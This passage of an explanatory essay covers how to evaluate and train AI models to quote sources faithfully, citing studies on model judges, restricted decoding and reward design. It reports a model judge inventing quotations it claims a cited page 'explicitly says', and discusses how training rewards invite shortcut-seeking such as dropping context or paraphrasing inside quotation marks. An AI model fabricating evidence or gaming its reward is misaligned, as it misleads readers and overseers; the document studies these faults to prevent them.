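The readers should resemble the people who will use the model, so a developer testing a tool for nurses should recruit nurses. The evaluator should assign readers to the two versions at random. If doctors read the guideline and patients read the quotation, the score will reflect differences in medical training as well as the altered words. Nobody should read both, because a person who has seen the dropped words will notice that they are missing.

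A quotation can also mislead two groups in opposite ways. It might make the minister's supporters think she regrets her vote and her opponents think she doesn't, leaving the overall share of readers who think she regrets it unchanged. The evaluator should therefore compare the results for any groups likely to read the quotation differently.

Whoever picks the questions can strongly influence the score. A developer who wants a model to pass could ask only whether the minister voted for the scheme, while a politician who wants it to fail could keep adding questions until one produced a large difference. So someone with no stake in the result should write the questions and finalize them before anyone answers.

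Some questions can be the same for every quotation: what the speaker claims, how sure they are, what reason they give, and what they think of the people they mention. Since *Masson* counts tone as part of meaning, at least one question should ask how the speaker comes across. The writer can then add questions about the particular passage, but these shouldn't ask about its wording. "Did she use the word 'again'?" would separate the two groups perfectly but show nothing about meaning. The questions also shouldn't ask whether the speaker is right, which was the trial judge's mistake in *Price*.

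No court has said what share of readers a misquotation must mislead before the change is material. An evaluator could ask experienced editors to sort a few hundred altered quotations into harmless and material. The evaluator would then run the reader test on the same quotations and choose the threshold that best reproduces the editors' decisions. A threshold of 0.2 is a reasonable but arbitrary starting point.

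One threshold won't suit every question, because *D* measures how many readers got a different idea, not how much the difference matters. A misquoted guideline that leads 8% of nurses to believe a dangerous dose is correct is worse than a misquotation that makes 40% of readers think a minister was in a bad mood. Questions about safety need a lower threshold, and enough readers to detect a small difference reliably.

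The main objection to the method is how much reading it requires. With 200 readers for each quotation, testing 1,000 quotations would take 200,000 readings. An evaluator can do this to set standards and settle disputes, but needs a less laborious method for everyday grading.

### Model judges

The cheaper option is a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's output, but it may make the same errors it is meant to catch.

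*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models notice when a legal citation doesn't support the sentence it is attached to. The study took real citations from court opinions and lawyers' briefs and introduced errors, mainly by changing citations to point to a different case or to the wrong page of the right case. The model judging each citation saw the paragraph and the text of the cited page (or the whole case, if the citation gave no page), then answered yes or no on whether the citation supported the sentence, and gave a reason.

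The fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Most of the wrong-page examples contained a direct quotation. In 92% of the examples with quotations that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page.

In one example, a court opinion quoted an earlier judgment as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context". The altered citation led to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, explaining that the page "explicitly says" something similar, and quoted a sentence that isn't there. In about two-thirds of its misses, GPT-5 described an explicit statement that wasn't on the page. A developer who spot-checks a model judge by reading its reasons would find these explanations convincing.

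Verma then gave the models stricter instructions. They had to check that any quoted words appeared on the page and that this particular page supported the claim. They could say "expressly states" only if they had found the words or a close paraphrase. The table shows the effect on three models' answers about court opinions. False alarms are correct citations that the judge rejected.

| Model | Wrong pages caught, before | After | False alarms, before | After |
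|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 68.8% | 11.6% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |

Verma concludes that the instructions made models more sceptical overall, but not more selective. That is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which began rejecting more than a third of the correct citations. The conclusion seems too harsh on Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 percentage points more of the errors while its false alarm rate rose by one point. But Opus 4.6 still missed almost half of the wrong pages.

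The study is limited as evidence about misquotation because the quotations were genuine and their words appeared elsewhere in the same judgment. It shows how well a judge notices missing words, not altered ones. Three legal analysts checked a small sample of 23 citations from each collection and agreed with the expected answers 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, so some of the supposed errors may have been acceptable citations.

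GPT-5 did much better in the tests by Liu and colleagues, where it could search the judgments and read them in stages. It caught 95.2% of the quotations with swapped synonyms and 83.2% of the misrepresented rulings. The two studies used different errors, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the search and reading tools helped, because GPT-5 caught 84.4% of all the errors with them and 58.2% without.

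A developer can check for exact words with ordinary string matching, which won't report a sentence that isn't on the page. The model judge should receive only quotations that the program has matched to a passage, and should decide only whether the meaning or context has changed. It should also have to copy out the words it relies on, so that the program can check those too.

### False alarms when errors are rare

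If material alterations are rare, most of the quotations that even a good judge flags can be false alarms. Suppose a model writes 1,000 quotations, of which 40 have material alterations. A judge with 90% recall catches 36 of those 40. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 960, it produces 48 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material alteration | 36 | 4 | 40 |
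| No material alteration | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 84 quotations, but only 36, or 43%, have material alterations. This share is the judge's *precision*. Counting every flag as an error would give an error rate of 8.4%, when the true rate is 4%.

The same judge would look excellent on a test with 500 bad quotations and 500 good ones. It would flag 450 of the bad ones and 25 of the good ones, for a precision of 95%. Test designers often use a mixture like this because it yields plenty of errors to study. Liu and colleagues put errors into half of their excerpts from briefs, and note that this isn't the real error rate. Across the whole dataset, about a quarter of the citations were false. Even at that rate, GPT-5's precision with search tools was only 40.8%, and it would probably be lower on filings with fewer errors.

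A few of the false alarms may have been real errors, because the system also found more than ten mistakes lawyers had made in the original briefs. A different system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8, had a precision of 76.1% but caught only 62.8% of the errors.

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can correct the total. If *f* is the share of quotations flagged, *r* the recall and *a* the false-alarm rate, then:

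true error rate = (*f* − *a*) / (*r* − *a*)

In the example, this gives (0.084 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 0.04, which is correct. But the result is sensitive to small errors in *a*. If the judge flags 6% of good quotations and the evaluator assumes 5%, the formula gives about 5.1% instead of 4%. To estimate *a* well, people have to grade a random sample that includes quotations the judge didn't flag. The formula also doesn't identify which of the 84 flagged quotations are bad.

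Running the program before the judge helps more. Suppose the program finds that 880 of the 1,000 quotations match their sources exactly. An exact quotation can't have altered wording, so all 40 material alterations are among the other 120. The judge now flags 36 of those 40 and, at the same false-alarm rate, four of the 80 harmless ones, which raises its precision from 43% to 90%. In practice it will probably raise more false alarms, because harmless rewordings are harder to judge than exact copies. If it wrongly flagged 20% of them, its precision would still be 69%. The 880 exact quotations need a separate check for context. Errors there are likely to be rare, so false alarms will again be a problem.

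### Models in place of readers

A developer could also replace the human readers with a model, asking some sessions about the quotation and others about the source. Arbel (2025) used a similar design in *The Generative Reasonable Person* to study how models judge what is reasonable. Because each session starts with no memory of the others, it can serve as a separate participant that sees only one version and cannot adjust its answer to fit the other.

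Arbel used language models to simulate nearly 10,000 decisions and reproduced patterns from three published studies of ordinary people's judgments about negligence, consent and contracts. The models captured what matters to people better than how much it matters, exaggerating some effects and shrinking others. A score threshold of 0.2 that works for people may therefore be too high or too low for a panel of models.

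Another problem is that models' answers can vary much less than people's. Patel and colleagues asked 26 models and 500 people for numbers in 25 legal situations, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of the people gave a reasonable number, as the models did, and the rest gave an ideal one. The models' answers were mostly within the human range, but nearly every model said 24 hours for the landlord. On some questions, the models' answers were also far from typical human ones. The median for how long the government may hold an immigrant before deportation was 10 days among people and 90 among models.

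Uniform answers could make a bad quotation look harmless. In the housing example, 46% of the people who read the quotation thought the minister regretted her vote. If every model session gave the more common answer, that she didn't, the results for the quotation and the source would match, and the score would fall from 0.41 to zero.

The models' answers were also somewhat closer to those of people who were white, male, older and more educated, so a panel of models could miss a misunderstanding common among other readers.

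The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether insurance policies covered various losses, as an ordinary English speaker would understand the terms. They phrased each of 138 questions in nine ways. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and question produced the same verdict across all nine phrasings.

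This makes the models look worse than they were, because some of the phrasings would confuse people too. In one, the model had to say whether it disagreed with the statement that John is not covered. GPT-4 gave the same verdict for at least eight of the nine phrasings in about half of the scenarios. At its best, it matched the majority of human participants 83% of the time, but only after the researchers had used the human answers to choose the cut-off between yes and no. Answering "covered" every time would have scored 61%. Most of the other models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, so the study is weak evidence about current models, but it is still a good reason to ask each question in several ways.

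A developer who asks a model judge what a quotation means and accepts a single reply assumes that there is one correct answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) identifies the same assumption in questions like the one Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, put to ChatGPT when he asked for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute. The reader measurement avoids this assumption by recording how opinion divides, but a panel of models helps only if its answers divide roughly as people's do.

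None of these studies tested whether models can predict how an altered quotation changes what people think the speaker said. A developer would have to run the reader test on a few hundred quotations, first with people and then with models, and compare the scores. Until someone does this, models are better suited to suggesting questions and picking out doubtful quotations for people to read.

### Why the *Masson* passages make a poor test set

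The six passages in *Masson* are far too few to test a model judge, although each comes with the printed words, the taped words and a ruling from the U.S. Supreme Court. Kennedy sent five of them to a jury, so a model judge that called every alteration material would agree with him on five out of six, or 83%, without reading the passages.

The answers are also probably in the models' training data. The opinion is free to read on a government website, and lawyers and journalists have discussed it for 35 years. A model that calls "intellectual gigolo" a material change may be repeating the ruling. Arbel had the same concern about well-known cases and used scenarios unlikely to be in the training data. An evaluator could make the psychoanalyst a chemist, reword both versions, and check whether the model gives the same verdict.

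The labels are unreliable too. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled only on what a jury could find, and Kennedy described the difference as material more firmly for some passages than for others. He left "sex, women, fun" to the jury without finding that the two versions differed in meaning. The later verdicts are also unreliable as labels, because the two juries disagreed and the second could reject some of Masson's claims without comparing meanings.

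Other court cases have similar faults. People rarely sue over small changes, so law reports contain few harmless misquotations, but a test needs many of them to measure false alarms.

The cases are still useful as patterns for new examples. An evaluator can take a recent speech that no model has trained on and write two altered versions of one sentence, changing the same number of words in each. One version might replace "large" with "big", and the other might replace "may" with "will". A judge that only detects changed words will treat the two alike. Human readers can then label the versions using the reader test.

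Having a model write the alterations would save time, but people need to check each one, because Verma found that the model often changed text belonging to other citations. The set should also include real misquotations from models, since these may contain errors nobody would think to invent. The evaluator should keep part of the set private, because published examples may end up in later models' training data.

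## Training and building models to quote faithfully

A developer whose model misquotes its sources can train the model to copy more accurately, or can let the model choose which words to quote and have software copy them. Only software can guarantee the wording, but training can affect choices that software doesn't make, such as whether to quote at all.

### Copying by software

In the simplest design, the model gives the location of a passage and never writes out its words. Anthropic, which develops Claude, offers this to programmers who build on its models. According to the documentation, Anthropic's *Citations*, the feature works in three steps:

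1. Software splits each supplied document into sentences.
2. Claude writes its answer and attaches to a claim a reference to one sentence, or to several in a row.
3. Software looks up the reference and returns the sentences themselves, along with their position in the document.

Claude never retypes the quoted passage, so it can't change a word or drop a "no". Willison credits the idea to Matt Yeung, who called it "Deterministic Quoting". The method also saves money, because Anthropic doesn't charge for the copied text as output.

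The guarantee covers only the passages that the software returns. Claude writes the rest of the answer itself and can still put words in quotation marks there, so developers should check those quotations against the source. Developers who use the feature to extract particular facts also have to check that each fact comes with a citation, since Anthropic doesn't promise that it will.

Programmers can also divide a document into blocks themselves, which Anthropic recommends for transcripts. If each block is one speaker's turn, a program can store the speaker's name with the block and print it beside the quotation. A reader would then see Yulia Svyrydenko's name next to "balanced and fair", even if the model's sentence credited Volodymyr Zelensky.

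In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a research tool that returns only quotations. It searches about 114,000 papers on computational linguistics for passages relevant to a question. A small model, with 150 million parameters, then scores every token in a passage for how likely it is to help answer the question. The program keeps the tokens that score at least 0.2, drops fragments of fewer than ten characters, and joins neighbouring fragments no more than 20 characters apart. Joining them also restores short words that the model skipped in the middle of a sentence, such as "no".

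The paper's title calls the tool "hallucination-free", which is true of the wording. But the tool often picks different words from those a person would pick. The researchers marked the useful words in 100 pairs of questions and passages by hand. Of the words the small model selected, 65.4% were among those the researchers had marked (its precision), and it found 45.4% of all the marked words (its recall). The usual way to combine the two is the *F1 score*:

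F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 53.6%, compared with 48.7% for the best larger language model they tried. The scores could partly reflect how hard the task is for people, since the researchers found it subjective and used only 20 questions.

One question was how many training examples a hate speech study used after downsampling, which means deliberately removing some of the data. The search found a passage that listed many dataset sizes but didn't mention downsampling. The small model correctly selected nothing, but several other systems returned some of the text. A reader who gets a precise figure copied exactly from a real paper will probably take it as the answer.

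### Restricting the next token

Another design lets the model write the quotation but blocks any token that would depart from the source. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early DeepMind system that used this design. GopherCite wrote a claim, a document title and a quotation, marking where each began and ended. A program used these markers to determine which tokens the model could write next. The claim could contain any text, but the title had to be that of a document in the prompt, and the quotation had to be a continuous run of tokens from one of those documents.

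If *A* is the set of permitted tokens, the program sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest:

P′(*x*) = P(*x*) / Σₐ∈*A* P(*a*), for *x* in *A*

Suppose the source contains the sentence "The committee found no evidence that the drug reduces mortality in patients over 65", and the model has quoted "The committee found". For the next token, it gives "evidence" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.3, and the closing marker 0.1. If "evidence" never follows that phrase in the source, the program rules it out, which raises the probability of "no" to 0.75 and that of the closing marker to 0.25.

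Without the restriction, GopherCite's model quoted perfectly only about 75% of the time after brief training on about 5,000 examples. The best current models do far better when prompted to copy, so the restriction corrects few errors in their output and matters more for small models.

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested it on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B. Their framework, FullCite, requires a document label and a verbatim passage after every claim. They compared three versions:

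- **Prompt only:** the instructions ask for exact quotations, and nothing enforces them.
- **Restricted decoding:** a program limits the tokens, as in GopherCite.
- **Repair:** the model quotes freely, and a program replaces each inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the document, if the two are similar enough.

They also tested an earlier system, ReClaim. It also restricts decoding, but it uses two specially trained models, one for claims and one for evidence. The table shows F1 scores for choosing the right passage on three sets of questions.

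| Method | Model | ASQA (general knowledge) | BioASQ (biomedicine) | ExpertQA (32 fields) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullCite, prompt only | Qwen | 12.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| FullCite, prompt only | Gemma | 12.4 | 28.8 | 16.0 |
| FullCite, restricted decoding | Qwen | 55.1 | 17.4 | 27.2 |
| FullCite, restricted decoding | Gemma | 30.0 | 20.8 | 27.3 |
| ReClaim, restricted decoding | Qwen | 58.2 | 44.0 | 33.6 |
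| ReClaim, restricted decoding | Gemma | 42.2 | 10.3 | 13.1 |
| FullCite, repair | Qwen | 61.9 | 24.2 | 28.4 |
| FullCite, repair | Gemma | 41.8 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

Neither system is clearly better. ReClaim did better than FullCite's restricted decoding on all three sets with Qwen, but worse on two of them with Gemma. FullCite needs no training, and it also has to name the document, which ReClaim does not.

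Both systems often quoted a different passage from the one in the answer key, even when restricted decoding made the wording exact. Finding the right document was easier. On ExpertQA, Qwen with FullCite's restricted decoding scored 65.8 for the document and 27.2 for the passage. These scores probably understate performance a little, because a document may contain several passages that support a claim.

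Restricted decoding can also leave the user without an answer. If the model fails to produce a valid quotation, FullCite tries up to three more times with more randomness. If those attempts also fail, it replies that it can't answer from the documents. Yeginbergen and colleagues report that retries failed around 40% of the time on ASQA. Declining to answer is better than giving a false quotation, but a plain paraphrase would often have been more useful.

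Repair avoids some of these failures but can leave a quotation that contradicts the claim it is supposed to support. FullCite compares the model's quotation with a source sentence by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number that appear in either, and accepts a match at 0.7. If a model quotes the drug sentence without "no", the similarity is 12/13, or 0.92, so the program restores the real sentence. The quotation is now exact, but it contradicts the model's remaining claim that the drug reduces mortality. A careful reader might notice, but the program should have the model rewrite the claim whenever a repair changes the quotation's meaning.

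### What exact copying leaves open

Restricted decoding stops the model from dropping "no" in the middle of a quotation, but not from starting the quotation just after it. If a source says the committee found "no evidence that the drug reduces mortality", the model can still write that the committee found "evidence that the drug reduces mortality", because those words appear in the source in that order. Copying whole sentences, as Anthropic's feature does, prevents this error, but it doesn't help when the crucial words are in another sentence, as they were in Frederick Price's sermon about the yacht.

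In GopherCite and FullCite, the model writes its claim before it picks a quotation. Menick and colleagues express this as a product of two probabilities:

P(answer, quotation | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quotation | answer, question, documents)

The second term depends on the answer, so a model that has misread the source will tend to pick words that fit the misreading. Having it quote before it writes the claim might help, although a model can misread a passage it has just copied.

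GopherCite's results show how much the choice of passage matters. On explanatory questions, people judged 20.7% of answers both reasonable and supported when an untrained version of the model wrote its own quotations under a restriction meant to keep them exact. The figure was 42.1% when a program instead picked the passage most similar to the model's answer. Training the model and choosing the best of 16 answers raised it to 66.9%. All three methods aimed to give exact quotations, so most of the difference must come from the answers and the choice of passages.

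A well-chosen quotation can still accompany a false claim. When someone asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page describing "it gives you wings" as the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as supported. The model had presented a slogan as fact, but the quotation included the word "slogan", so a reader could see the mistake.

The order of the documents can also skew which ones a model quotes. On BioASQ, where every question came with five documents, 81.8% of FullCite's citations pointed to the first two. If a user asks what experts think of a drug, a model like this will mostly quote the experts the search engine listed first. The answer could then misrepresent the range of opinion even if each quotation is faithful.

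Menick and colleagues suggest having a second model look for quotations that count against the claim. A developer could check for missing context in the same way, by asking the second model to find the omitted words that would most change the reader's conclusion. In the drug example, it would only have to find the "no". But the second model needs the whole document, not just the passage the first model saw.

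### Training a model to copy

Training may help when software can't do the copying. For example, a model may have to quote part of a sentence within its own prose, or run on a school's computer without a commercial citation service.

In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, Chen and Ou (2026) aimed for a small model that could turn parent interviews into draft education plans for children with special needs. It had to run offline to keep the children's records private. Each concern in a plan comes with a quotation meant to be the parent's own words.

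Researchers trained Breeze, a model with seven billion parameters, on 582 examples. Two special-education teachers had corrected the drafts for 15 of these, and GPT-5.4 generated the rest in the same style. The researchers tested Breeze on ten new interviews and counted a quotation as verbatim if it appeared in the transcript after a program had standardised characters and removed spaces. The table compares Breeze with four larger models that had no special training.

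| Model | Verbatim quotations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Breeze before training | 7 of 28 | 25.0% |
| Breeze after training | 17 of 21 | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38 of 40 | 95.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34 of 36 | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 of 32 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 of 32 | 40.6% |

The improvement in Breeze is large, but its exact size is uncertain. With only 21 quotations, a 95% confidence interval for the 81.0% runs from about 60% to 92%. The interviews were also all synthetic, so none contained a real parent's interruptions and half-finished sentences. On 55 more synthetic interviews, the trained model quoted verbatim 87.4% of the time, which suggests that the result wasn't due to chance.

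The low figures for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash are weak evidence of how well they can copy, because the prompt called for concerns in the parent's own words but included no instruction to copy them exactly. In the study of clinical guidelines, where the prompt did include an instruction to copy exactly, 94.3% of GPT-5.4's citations matched character for character. A developer should therefore try a clearer instruction before paying for training.

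Breeze's figures in the table come from a version that used restricted decoding, which constrained the format of the plan but not the words of the quotations. Without restricted decoding, the trained model did slightly better, with 21 of 24 quotations verbatim. The check also ignored relevance, so a model could score 100% by quoting a line such as "Good morning, teacher" in every plan.

Training can also encourage a model to copy from memory. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Verifiable by Design* with a method they call Quote-Tuning. They had Llama 2, an older Meta model, write several answers to each question. A program scored each answer by the share of its 25-character strings that appear in Wikipedia, then paired a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length. The researchers trained the model to favour the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

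They used *direct preference optimisation*, which adjusts a model to reduce this loss:

L = −log σ(β [log(π(*y*₊) / π₀(*y*₊)) − log(π(*y*₋) / π₀(*y*₋))])

Here *y*₊ is the preferred answer and *y*₋ is the other one. π is the probability the model being trained gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the original model gives to it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as training makes the preferred answer more likely, and the other answer less likely, than they were under the original model, and β controls the strength of this effect.

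The average score rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. One earlier answer wrongly named LeBron James as the player with the most basketball awards. The new answer correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, in phrases largely taken from Wikipedia.

But Quote-Tuning rewards copied strings even without quotation marks. A reader can't tell which words came from Wikipedia without running the same program. The score is also a poor measure of faithfulness. Suppose Wikipedia contained the drug sentence and no similar text. A model that left out "no" would still score 67%, because 38 of the altered sentence's 57 strings appear in the original. The faithful paraphrase ("found no proof that the drug cuts deaths") would score zero.

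### Designing the reward

A developer who wants a model to quote faithfully, not just copy strings, needs a better reward. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model learns whatever earns a high score, including shortcuts the developer didn't want.

The most obvious reward gives one point for each quotation that appears word for word in the source. This reward favours short quotations, because they offer fewer chances for error, and a model could score best by quoting only "the drug". When Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite, they subtracted points for quotations that were inexact, empty or shorter than a set minimum. A minimum length rules out "the drug", but not "evidence that the drug reduces mortality", which has 40 characters.

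A reward based only on meaning has the opposite fault. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) describes such a reward for ordinary citations. A sentence earns points if another model judges that the passages it cites together imply it, and loses points otherwise. That makes sense for sentences without quotation marks, but if the reward were applied to quotations, it would give full marks to "found no proof that the drug cuts deaths", and the model would learn that it may put paraphrases in quotation marks. A reward based on *Masson*'s rule, which would penalize only material changes, would have the same effect.

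Checking whether the source implies the quotation also misses harmful omissions. The housing minister's full statement implies everything in the shortened quotation that left out "and I'd vote for it again", so the shortened version would get a full score even though it could make readers think she regrets her vote.

A better reward penalises faults of wording and meaning separately:

score = −(*w* + 3*m*)

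Here *w* is 1 if the words in quotation marks contain an unmarked change, and *m* is 1 if the answer gives a materially wrong idea of what the source said, whether through changed words, missing context or a bad introduction. Each is otherwise 0. The table applies this to the drug sentence.

| What the model writes | *w* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence, quoted exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
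| The committee found no proof that the drug cuts deaths among patients older than 65. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same paraphrase in quotation marks | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The committee found "evidence that the drug reduces mortality". | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| The committee found that the drug reduces mortality. | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| "The committee found evidence that the drug reduces mortality in patients over 65." | 1 | 1 | −4 |

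A fabricated quotation would normally score −4 too. Accurate open paraphrase loses no points. If the paraphrase is wrong, removing the quotation marks reduces the penalty by only one point, so the model gains little from the trick that Vice Chancellor Will criticised in *Leiske*. The weight of 3 is arbitrary, and a developer building a tool for hospitals might choose 10.

Penalties alone would teach the model never to quote, because a paraphrase carries no risk of a wording error. The developer therefore also has to reward quotations that are useful to the reader. In an invented example, a useful quotation earns 0.5 points, a harmless change loses 1 and a material change loses 4. When the model has the source in its prompt, it makes harmless changes in 10% of its quotations and material ones in 2%. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 1 + 0.02 × 4, or 0.18, which is less than the reward, so the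 model scores higher by quoting. When it quotes from memory, the rates rise to 50% and 10%. The expected penalty is 0.9, so the model scores higher by paraphrasing, as a careful editor would want it to do without the source.

A program can determine *w* by comparing strings. For *m*, the developer needs a model judge, and the judge's mistakes do more harm in training than in an evaluation. If the judge tends to overlook missing context, the model being trained will learn to leave context out whenever that makes an answer look better. GopherCite's judge had this weakness because the researchers gave it only the question, the claim and the quotation, so that it would have the same information as a user. A judge of *m* must be given the source as well, and people should regularly check a sample of the answers it scores highly.

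### Training models not to copy

Reproducing long passages from training data can infringe copyright or reveal private information, so developers have good reasons to discourage models from doing it. But training a model to avoid this can also make it worse at quoting.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *ParaPO*. They gave a model the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages that it continued most accurately. Another model paraphrased each passage. The researchers then used the same training method as Quote-Tuning, but with the paraphrase as the preferred text and the original as the rejected one.

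After the training, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced only 1.6% of a set of book extracts, down from 15.6%, as intended. But it also became much worse at famous quotations. When asked for the openings of public-domain books and for well-known poems, its success rate fell from 26.5% to 1.5%. The rate fell from 31.0% to 12.5% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 28.0% to 5.5% for Tulu 3 8B.

Even the higher figures overstate how often the models quoted exactly. An answer counted as a success if more than half of the first 50 words matched in the right order, even with other words in between. A model could get 20 of those words wrong in *A Tale of Two Cities* and still pass. All three models are small, and larger ones remember more of their training data.

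If training has taught a model to reword remembered text, it may put a smooth paraphrase in quotation marks when a user asks for the opening of a Dickens novel. The rewording doesn't help readers, and it doesn't benefit the publisher either, because the book is out of copyright.

Chen and colleagues found a partial solution. They trained another version of Tulu with instructions that included either "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No". When the line allowed copying, they made the original the preferred text, and they mixed in ordinary training examples to protect the model's other abilities. With copying allowed, its success rate on famous quotations was 27.5%, almost the same as before the training. With copying forbidden, the rate was 10.5%, and the share of web extracts it reproduced fell from 19.9% to 7.6%. The model evidently still had the quotations memorized and had learned when to reproduce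 them.

But a single switch for a whole conversation is too crude for most writing. A speechwriter may want one exact line from Lincoln in an otherwise original speech. The developer could instead train the model to copy inside quotation marks and use its own words outside them. The developer would also need to limit the length of quotations, or the model could reproduce a whole novel by putting it in quotation marks. Copyright law generally allows short quotations in criticism and news reporting, so a limit of a few sentences would still cover most of the quotations that journalists and researchers need.

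A model should say when a passage is too long to quote, or when it can't check its memory against a source, and offer a summary or a link instead. Developers should include this in their published rules for model behaviour, because a rule against reproducing copyrighted text can otherwise lead a model to change a few words and keep the quotation marks. They should also test how accurately the model copies from supplied documents before and after training it to do this. A lawyer who pastes in a contract and asks for the termination clause needs its exact words, even if the model has learned to paraphrase everything it remembers.
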